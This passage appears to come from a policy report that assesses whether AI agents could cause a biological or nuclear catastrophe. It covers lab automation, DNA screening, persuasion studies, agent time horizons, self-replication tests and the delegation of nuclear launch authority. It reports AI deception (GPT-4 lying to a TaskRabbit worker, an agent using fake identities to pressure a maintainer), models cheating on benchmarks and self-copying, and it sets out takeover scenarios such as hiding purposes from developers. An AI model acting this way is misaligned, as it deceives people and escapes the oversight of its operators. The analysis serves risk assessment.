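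The usual reply is that there are far more beginners than experts, so even a small improvement among beginners could create many more potential attackers. Both arguments are reasonable and support testing both groups. Trials with experts are harder to run because experts vary more than beginners do; one researcher may have three years' experience and another twenty. Righetti adds that success is harder to define when the work is new.

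An AI-initiated attack would differ from all of these trials. The participants in Massachusetts set their own pace, decided when to ask for help and chose which answers to trust. An agent directing someone would make those choices itself. It might do better than the trial suggests, because it could ask for a photograph when a beginner wouldn't think to send one, or worse, because it would have to detect mistakes from what that person showed or told it. A trial in which an AI supervises people doing an equally harmless task would be more relevant here than another trial of AI as an adviser.

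### Tacit knowledge and the historical programmes

The red button is a small example of why tacit knowledge matters. The sociologist Harry Collins documented a larger one in the 1970s, when he followed British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. The design was in published papers, but he found no team that had succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful team had been in contact with people who had already built one.

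The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example in biology. In the early 1990s it had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own premises, and members with scientific degrees, including a head of biological work with graduate training. It attempted several biological attacks, but none is known to have killed anyone. In 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon.

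Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members of the sect for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security. They thought that a lack of hands-on skill had hampered the sect's biological work, and that its strict hierarchy had made projects easy to start and fund but distorted how members judged their progress. A better adviser would have helped with the skills, but would probably have helped less with a leader whom nobody dared to contradict.

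The Soviet Union had far greater resources. From the early 1970s it ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people at its height, much of it hidden behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, found that one site couldn't easily repeat another's results from documents, and that experienced staff had to pass on what they knew in person. Despite the programme's expert staff and state funding, an accidental release from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979.

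But the Soviet programme did eventually produce weapons, so a lack of tacit knowledge delayed it but didn't stop it. If the FBI was right about the 2001 letters, one man already had the necessary skills and didn't need a large organisation. The historical record therefore gives good reason to doubt that a newcomer with money and a plan would succeed, but much less reason to doubt that an experienced specialist could.

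The amount of tacit knowledge a task requires is also hard to judge in advance. Specialists expected the Massachusetts beginners to struggle with growing cells, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of those without AI succeeded. More than four in five failed to assemble DNA, which depends more on choosing correctly from written information. The science policy organisation FAS (2026) reports that experts consider tacit knowledge one reason AI's effect on biological work is so hard to measure.

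An AI agent would have read far more than the scientists in these programmes, but published work was already the easiest part of the field's knowledge to get. A model can learn tacit skills only if someone records them in video, sensor data or detailed notes. Automated laboratories produce such records as a by-product, so automation could help an AI agent learn these skills as well as carry out physical work.

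### Automated laboratories

Laboratory robots could, in principle, let an AI agent do without human helpers. Researchers have been connecting language models to such machines for several years. In 2023, Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned and ran well-known chemical reactions. The system made the decisions, but people carried the samples between machines.

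OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 had to make a routine way of copying DNA more efficient. The experiments used only harmless material. Over five rounds, GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of one part of the procedure, using the results of each round to suggest the next. It also proposed 13 versions of a second part. People answered clarifying questions but did not otherwise guide its choices. The best combination produced 79 times as many correct copies as the standard procedure from the same amount of DNA.

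GPT-5 did no physical work in this experiment. Scientists carried out the proposals, measured the results and uploaded the data. They also postponed proposals that needed materials the laboratory didn't have on hand. When they retested the eight most promising results, many of the improvements shrank, so both the quality of the ideas and the experimenters' care in checking them matter.

Red Queen Bio and another company, Robot on Rails, then built a robot that turned instructions in plain English into movements. It used a camera to find the equipment and ran both the standard procedure and an improved one. The robot achieved a 2.1-fold improvement, close to the 2.4-fold improvement when people did the work. But its total yield was roughly ten times lower, which OpenAI attributed partly to how precisely it handled liquids and controlled temperature. The lower yield may not matter for research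 that only compares two methods, but it matters more when the aim is to produce something.

In *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for biology agents, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the software for a robot that moves liquids between containers. Sequencing confirmed that the robot, using a commercial kit and harmless test material, joined pieces of DNA correctly in all three attempts. o4-mini is now far from the best model available. In simulated versions of the same task, nine human experts averaged 0.20 out of 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored perfectly in every run. The experts had no AI assistance and at most five hours, and the task required programming as well as biology.

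The human assistant still did a good deal of the work, giving the model the manufacturer's instructions, sending it photographs of the machine, and telling it what was in each container. When a program failed to start, the assistant passed the error message back. The model usually fixed the fault on the first try, and nobody had to change a program once it ran.

| Demonstration | What the AI system did | What people did |
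|---|---|---|
| Coscientist | Planned chemical reactions and ran the machines | Moved samples between machines |
| GPT-5 and Red Queen Bio | Proposed procedures and learned from the results | Did the experiments, measured and uploaded the results |
| Red Queen Bio's robot | Turned written instructions into movements | Built and adjusted the robot, and chose the procedures to run |
| Liu and colleagues' robot | Calculated quantities and wrote the control program | Supplied materials and photographs, loaded the program, passed on errors |

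In all four cases, the AI system did more of the thinking than of the physical work. The remaining human work required less and less expertise. Moving a tray between machines or copying an error message into a chat window takes little training. That makes this work easier to automate or delegate, but an agent still needs it done, because an experiment stops if nobody refills the machine.

The tasks chosen for all these projects also suited a machine because they were short, used standard materials and had a clear measure of success. A robot set up for one such task can't necessarily do another. RAND's extinction study assumed that an AI system without human helpers would need robots capable of general tasks, and a machine that moves liquids on a bench is far less capable than that.

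Whoever runs a laboratory decides whose instructions its machines will accept. In a university or company, that usually means the laboratory's head, its safety staff and whoever manages its computers. Some firms run *cloud laboratories*, where customers send instructions over the internet and the firm's machines and staff do the experiments. People at the firm still choose its customers, decide which experiments to accept, and handle the materials and waste.

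An AI agent could get to use a laboratory because people authorized it to, or because it obtained access that nobody intended. Approving every experiment by hand is slow, so researchers have good reason to give agents more authority. But a laboratory that let an agent order materials and run experiments without review would remove human checks that exist today. How quickly laboratories do this will probably depend as much on commercial decisions as on improvements in robotics.

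### Defences and their legal status

Governments and companies defend against biological attacks by making materials harder to obtain, controlling what happens inside laboratories, detecting outbreaks and limiting their effects.

Suppliers of made-to-order DNA have for years voluntarily checked their customers and orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of an article in *Science*, reports that the United States published a national policy on 5 November 2026 that will require federally funded researchers to buy from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by October 2027.

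NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends that Congress extend the requirement beyond federally funded science. In January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write screening regulations. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed mandatory screening in June, according to Guerra. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins expects that American rules might spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to follow them to sell in the United States.

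Rules for laboratories are older and firmer. In the United States, a laboratory must register with the government before it can hold any pathogen on a federal list, and the FBI checks the people who will have access. Many countries have similar licensing systems. Laboratories also have biosafety rules, which are meant to prevent accidents rather than attacks.

Outbreak detection and medical response depend more on funding than on legal duties. The International Health Regulations oblige most countries to report outbreaks that could spread across borders, but a country without enough laboratories and doctors may not notice one in time. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* added AI to its list of technology priorities and called for investment in disease surveillance, medical countermeasures and methods for tracing a pathogen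 to its source. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from a Harvard group, makes a related case that covers response and resilience as well as prevention.

### RAND's nine measures

A RAND report from August 2026, with Guerra as lead author, proposed nine measures against large AI-enabled biological attacks. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes their four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. For example, legitimate scientists might keep access to the biological data most open to misuse, while the general public would not. Guerra admits that such limits could slow research that saves lives.

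RAND's researchers wanted several measures because attackers differ. They considered six types, from individuals or small groups with few resources to states with science nearly as advanced as America's. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), they concluded that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training but mostly can't stop a government, which is easier to deter. They also suggested that AI companies, DNA suppliers and public agencies share warning signs, since a pattern might be visible only when the signs are combined.

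The most difficult of the nine measures would take more than four years to build, and several would work less well if the United States adopted them alone. The report also covers only events at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19, so it isn't a guide to preventing a local attack.

### If there were no human attacker

RAND's six types of attacker are all people or governments. An AI agent acting without authorisation would be an unusual addition, because it might know as much as a large team of specialists but have no hands, premises or materials. Restricting information would do little against an agent that had already learned it in training. Restricting materials and facilities should work much better, as it does against a person with few resources.

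Checking the DNA in an order works the same way whether a person or an AI system decided to place it. Checking the customer is meant to identify people who shouldn't have the material, so it would reveal less about an AI agent working inside a legitimate organisation. In that case, the organisation's own rules about who approves orders and experiments would matter more.

Deterrence is the least certain. Guerra argues that would-be attackers may hold back if they expect investigators to trace an engineered pathogen to them. People fear prison and governments fear retaliation, but it isn't clear what would deter software. Criminal law and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, apply to people and states. The threat of being shut down might deter an AI agent, but only if it wanted to keep running and expected people to find out.

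Guerra's other form of deterrence, convincing attackers that an attack would achieve little, depends less on human psychology. Any AI system that compared its options would have less reason to attack if hospitals and vaccine makers could contain the outbreak quickly. But this wouldn't deter an agent that misread its situation and released a pathogen by mistake.

Biosafety is useful in that case because its rules cover harm that nobody intended. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will increase the amount and speed of biological work, and with it the opportunities for accidents. Better biosafety would reduce accidents and some kinds of misuse, since both are less likely when a laboratory controls its materials and supervises its work. The Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) similarly treats accidental release as a serious weakness even before AI speeds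 up research further. The same physical barriers and supervision would apply to work that an AI agent had started.

Outbreak detection, vaccines and hospitals would help regardless of who or what caused an epidemic. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that screening DNA orders is necessary but is only one of many tools. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. But these defences limit the harm only after a pathogen has reached people, and RAND's report concentrates on preventing its release.

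## Whether an AI could get people, money and time

An AI agent without hands, premises or materials would need other people to provide them, which is why RAND's four requirements include persuading or deceiving people. A willing accomplice could correct the agent's mistakes but would also know enough to call the police. Someone who thought they were doing an ordinary job would have less to report, but no reason to keep quiet about a strange request.

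Each additional helper makes discovery more likely. If each person who learns of the plan has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure is 5 percent with one helper, about 40 percent with ten and about 79 percent with thirty. People who refuse to help can also expose the plan. If one person in five agrees, finding ten helpers means approaching about fifty people, which raises the chance of exposure to about 92 percent.

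Organisations can keep secrets far better than that. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used three exposed secrets, including the American surveillance programmes that Edward Snowden revealed, to estimate the chance of exposure at roughly four in a million per person per year. At that rate, ten thousand people would have about a two in three chance of keeping a secret for ten years. But institutions can vet their staff and punish them for talking. An agent that recruited strangers would have no such control over them. An agent inside a secret state weapons programme, however, would benefit from the secrecy already around it.

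The agent would also have to hide its purpose from its developers and operators throughout the work. Starting a war might take much less help, perhaps only one officer who believes a false report, so the risk of discovery is mainly an obstacle to a biological attack.

### Persuasion experiments

AI models are now better than experts at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted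 about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and could win a £1,000 prize. The AI models beat them by writing more, producing 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

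In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some had first talked to Claude Opus 4.6, and others to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to donate.

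Participants in these experiments had also agreed to have a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday questions. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against their users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

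Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, too little to distinguish from zero. A more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect. By comparison, one open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

Lack of opportunity explains only part of the difference. Basic income never came up for 40 percent of the people in the covert group, but Velez and colleagues estimated that even those who read the arguments moved only about a fifth as much as people who had the open conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. The researchers had told the chatbot to be restrained, so a pushier one might have changed more minds, but users would have noticed it more easily. An agent looking for helpers would face the same problem, because open argument works much better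 but reveals what the agent wants.

### From changing an opinion to recruiting for a crime

Nobody has run an experiment on whether an AI model can talk people into a serious crime, because it would be unethical. Donating an extra 21 pence costs almost nothing, and changing your mind about basic income carries no risk of prison. A recruit would have to break the law, probably act against their own conscience, and keep going for weeks after the conversation that persuaded them. Average shifts in opinion are a poor guide to whether a model could recruit someone, because it could shift a thousand people's opinions by 13 points without bringing any of them close to helping with a murder.

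However, an agent could talk to thousands of people at once, a few of whom might already want to do harm, so it wouldn't need to persuade the average person. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had told a chatbot about his plan, and it had encouraged him. But he was planning the attack before he started using the chatbot, so it didn't recruit him.

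Money can also partly replace persuasion. In March 2024 several men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine. Dylan Earl had arranged the attack online with contacts in Russia's Wagner Group and recruited others to carry it out for pay. Police arrested him within weeks, and in 2025 a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. The case shows that some people will commit a serious crime for an employer they have never met. But arson takes one night and little skill, whereas a biological attack would take trained people a long time, and even this small group didn't stay hidden for long.

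There is very little evidence about agents pressuring real strangers. In the UK AISI test of July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused.

### Earning money and hiring people

AI agents have handled real money and got people to run errands, mostly in experiments that their developers supervised. In 2023, for example, researchers testing GPT-4 for OpenAI had it ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit website for the model.

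In 2025 Anthropic had Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude found suppliers, set prices and asked staff at Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, to restock the shelves. But it sold goods below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and its balance fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Anthropic reported that a later version mostly stopped losing money.

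The non-profit Sage runs AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents work together on open-ended goals. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity. They later organised a gathering in a San Francisco park, which 23 people attended.

The largest sums went to Truth Terminal, an experimental chatbot that posts on social media. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin, and fans then gave it cryptocurrency worth millions of dollars at its peak. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controlled the funds.

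In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman began letting AI agents offer people paid errands. A *Wired* reporter who signed up found mainly requests to promote AI start-ups, and earned nothing.

AI agents can evidently raise and spend a few thousand dollars, at least when a person has set up the accounts and the tasks are harmless. Aum Shinrikyo's failures suggest that more money would not necessarily help an agent much with a biological attack.

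### How long and how reliably agents work

METR measures an agent by its *time horizon*. The 50 percent horizon is the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing, measured by the hours a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs. When agents complete a task, they usually work several times faster than people.

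METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, in about 17 months agents would be able to finish tasks that take a person half a year. However, the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

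Some models also cheat, which makes their horizons hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. Cheating that fools an automatic check can't make a failed experiment work.

Most of METR's older tasks are self-contained software work that can be marked automatically. METR (2026) noted in January that none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person, which an agent directing helpers would have to manage constantly. The November update added tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed tests for METR's research, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5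 still came close to the required standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

Results from inside AI companies also show rapid improvement and uneven reliability. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and the agents completed an estimated 46 percent of them without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the software that runs models.

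The gap between tests and real work looks larger when an agent has to be reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. Its estimate from METR's results is 33 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data, which Faisal gives as about 16 minutes. A model that reliably completes tasks of nearly nine hours in METR's tests may therefore be equally reliable only on tasks of about 16 minutes in OpenAI's real research.

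An unreliable agent is less likely to finish a project the more steps it has. An agent with a 46 percent chance of success at each of ten steps would complete all ten only about once in 2,400 attempts. If it could try each step up to three times, its chance would rise to about 18 percent. This assumes that failures are due to chance, so a retry might succeed. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks near its time horizon and failed every time on another third, so retrying often wouldn't have helped.

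Trying again also works only if the agent notices that it has failed and the failure does no lasting damage. An agent can rerun a program that crashed, but it can't take back a request that made somebody suspicious. The figures for software therefore probably overstate how well today's agents would manage a secret project that relies on people. They could also be out of date within months, given how quickly OpenAI's success rate doubled.

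### Copies, power and repairs

An agent that could copy itself might outlast the computer it runs on or survive an attempt to shut it down. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, gave agents twelve tasks relevant to surviving and spreading without human help, and the agents completed only the easiest. In 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai instructed two models to make working copies of themselves. One succeeded in 50 percent of its trials and the other in 90 percent.

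UK AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) split self-copying and self-maintenance into 20 groups of tasks. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in 9 groups when only the hardest versions were counted. Even an agent that succeeds in only 7 percent of attempts would meet that standard. AISI concluded that the models of early 2025 could do many of the parts but posed no credible threat of copying themselves in the real world. Current models are far more capable, so that conclusion may no longer hold.

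Every copy of an AI needs a chip to run on, and chips need electricity, cooling and repairs. In 2024 Meta reported that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of the interruptions. Software handled nearly all of them with little help from engineers, but people still had to replace broken parts. Making new chips is even harder. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the most advanced ones, and it relies on parts from thousands of suppliers.

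This dependence gives an AI system with long-term goals a reason not to cause a disaster that stops people from going to work. If it caused one anyway, it could keep running only as long as the power stations and spare parts lasted. This reason is much weaker for a local attack or a distant war, which might leave the system's own data centres untouched. It also wouldn't apply to a system whose only goal was to finish a short task, or to one that thought it was in a simulation.

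An AI system's dependence on people may shrink as machines take over more physical work. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe a possible path in which AI systems first direct human workers and later run factories where robots build more robots. The AI system in *AI 2027* likewise has a robot economy before it attacks. Replacing everyone from miners to chip engineers would take years of construction, and people would have to approve and pay for the early stages, so they would have time to notice and could stop the construction. However, the first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's path requires no robots. If millions of people took their daily instructions from AI systems, an agent could get physical work done without persuading anyone.

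## Who can order a strike, and whether software could

The weapons and crews for a nuclear war already exist, so the main question is who can give the crews an order. No government is publicly known to have let software order a nuclear launch. If software ever gets that power, it will probably be because a government chose to grant it, and some of the military reasons for doing so are serious.

### How the United States orders a nuclear strike

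Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), this power comes from the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces it largely to policy tradition, beginning with a 1948 National Security Council paper. The political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz point out in *Out of the Loop* (2025) that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan let military commanders launch in certain circumstances.

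A nuclear strike order depends on *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, rules and equipment through which a country detects an attack, decides how to respond and launches its weapons. If American sensors picked up what looked like an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who would assess the threat and explain the options. The president could choose a prepared war plan from the "football", a case that a military aide keeps close by. If there was time, he could ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, for a different plan. He would then identify himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card he always carries, and STRATCOM would carry out the order.

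Military leaders can advise the president, but neither they nor Congress can overrule him. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects that doubts about an order's legality would usually lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal.

All of this might have to happen very quickly. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the missiles landed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* attributes this emphasis on speed to the Cold War fear of a sudden Soviet attack. But the president could also wait and still retaliate, because American submarines would probably survive an attack and bombers could take off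 early.

At the end of the chain of command, the Defense Department's two-person rule bars anyone from working alone with a nuclear weapon. In the underground centres that control land-based missiles, two officers check that an order is authentic, and both must act to launch the missiles. Many weapons also have coded locks.

| Step | What happens | What keeps people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, and officers judge whether it is real | Procedure; computers already do much of the detecting |
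| Consultation | Military leaders brief the president | Procedure |
| Decision | The president chooses whether and how to respond | Policy and law |
| Authentication | The president proves his identity with codes | Procedure and equipment |
| Execution | STRATCOM sends the order and crews launch the weapons | The two-person rule, plus launch controls and coded locks that need human action |

A government could change a procedure with an order, but physical safeguards would take longer to remove because it would have to redesign and test equipment before weapons could launch without a crew. Those safeguards don't protect against a bad decision, since a code confirms who gave an order but not whether the reasons for it were sound. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, past reforms aimed to stop rogue commanders and mistakes by crews, while today's proposals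 aim to prevent an unwise first strike by a president.

### Other nuclear-armed states

Britain's prime minister and France's president have similar authority. Each new British prime minister also writes letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have communications briefcases like the president's, but it's unclear from public sources whether the president needs their agreement.

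India and Pakistan each assign the decision to use nuclear weapons to a body that the prime minister chairs. China's nuclear forces answer to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping heads. Israel doesn't acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it hasn't published a procedure for using them.

North Korea's written rules are the most worrying. A 2022 law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces and requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law refers to a plan decided in advance, so it may mean standing orders to officers rather than a machine that launches by itself.

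### Delegation and outside control

A government could delegate launch authority to software completely, by building a system that launches weapons without further human action once someone has switched it on. It could also delegate only part of the decision. For example, leaders might give an advance order to retaliate if a nuclear weapon exploded on their territory, and leave a computer to judge whether one had.

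How much the software decides depends on the condition that triggers a launch. A simple circuit can check whether a sensor reading exceeds a set level. A system programmed to retaliate against "an attack on the country" would have to interpret evidence that might be incomplete or wrong, and an AI model could interpret it in ways its designers didn't anticipate. Leaders could keep the right to cancel the launch, but that might be little use if they had only seconds to act.

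Delegation could also happen gradually. Software might first help officers detect missiles, later recommend a response, and eventually prepare orders that a leader only had to approve. No single change would look like giving a machine control of nuclear weapons, and the last change might come in a crisis, when there was little time to debate it.

An AI system could also try to take control from outside, without authorisation. There is little public evidence on this. The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents can get into some civilian systems without permission, but nuclear command networks are separate and highly protected. Their details are secret, so outsiders can't tell how well they would withstand an attack, and the lack of a publicly known break-in is only weak evidence that they are secure.

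*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, reports war games in which many players who had a way to interfere with an opponent's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) chose to use it. The researchers gave players this ability as part of the game, so the result is evidence that governments would be tempted to interfere, but it doesn't show that an AI system could.

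### Perimeter

The closest historical precedent for delegation is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s often called "Dead Hand". Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone switched it on, Perimeter used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could no longer communicate with the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

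People disagree about how automatic Perimeter was. Popular accounts often describe a doomsday machine that could launch the Soviet arsenal with nobody involved. The journalist David Hoffman reported in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but kept a small crew of officers in the final step. He drew on Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Soviet command systems.

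If Hoffman is right, Perimeter gave officers the authority to launch and used machines to determine when they received it. But it's unclear how much freedom the officers had. They would have been in a bunker, cut off from their leaders, with standing orders for a nuclear attack on their country and instruments indicating that one was under way. They might have refused to launch, but nobody can know how likely that was.

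The system's purpose is also open to interpretation. Yarynich argued that it made the Soviet Union less likely to launch because of a mistaken warning, because leaders who knew that retaliation would happen even if they died could wait to see whether the warning was real. The argument is reasonable, but it holds only if the leaders trust the system and the system itself makes no errors.

In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. It isn't publicly known whether Russia has since added modern AI to it.

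### Why a government might delegate

The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared that an American first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation. An enemy that thinks such a strike could work has more reason to try one. In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that newer weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, were shortening the time for a decision so much that the United States might need an automated response system based on AI.

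Automation isn't the only way to deal with short warning times. Submarines that survive an attack can retaliate hours or days later. Britain's prime minister leaves a handwritten letter of instructions in case he or she dies, and other governments can authorise a deputy or commander to act. A country with few submarines and vulnerable missiles has more reason to consider automation than the United States does.

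Automation might also help a government make its nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out could destroy the country that made it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Leaders who gave the launch decision to a computer would similarly be giving up their ability to back down.

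Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether people find such threats more believable. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, Putin explicitly threatened a nuclear strike that he would order himself. In another, an AI system would launch the strike automatically if Russia's sensors detected that NATO had ignored the warning.

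They ran the experiment three times, first twice with members of the public and then once with members of Parliament (MPs). The second run dropped a sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because that sentence might have exaggerated the difference. The table compares responses to the automated threat with responses to the threat that left Putin in control.

| Participants | Belief that Russia would strike if NATO crossed the line | Opposition to crossing the line | Expected risk of an accidental strike |
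|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | Over 13 percentage points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference | Slightly higher | No clear difference |

The MPs put the chance of a Russian strike at about 39 percent in both versions, but they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

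Automation seems to make nuclear threats somewhat more effective, but the evidence is weakest for politicians, whose reactions matter most. Making an explicit nuclear threat had a clearer effect on the MPs than automating it did. The survey also used an imaginary crisis, and participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a leader could pretend to have automated a launch while keeping control, and the other side might doubt the claim and ignore the threat.

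In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the same researchers warn that governments may be tempted to build such systems for aggression as well as defence, which they don't recommend.

### The case against

An automated threat is believable because leaders can't stop the launch, but this also makes it dangerous, since they can't stop a launch triggered by mistake. Warning systems have produced false alarms, and people may trust a machine's output too readily. AI systems also have very little real data from which to learn what a nuclear attack looks like.

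Even a small risk can outweigh the benefit. Suppose a leader thinks nuclear war would be 1,000 times as bad as winning a crisis would be good. If automation made the other side 9 percentage points more likely to back down, raising the chance of nuclear war by about one in 11,000 would cancel out the gain. These numbers are illustrative, but nobody could test a launch system well enough to show that its risk of failure in a real crisis was that low.

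Threats can also backfire. In the first experiment, explicit nuclear threats, automated or not, made the public more willing to increase military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. A government that automated its arsenal to frighten its rivals might prompt them to automate theirs, and the automated systems could then be responding to each other.

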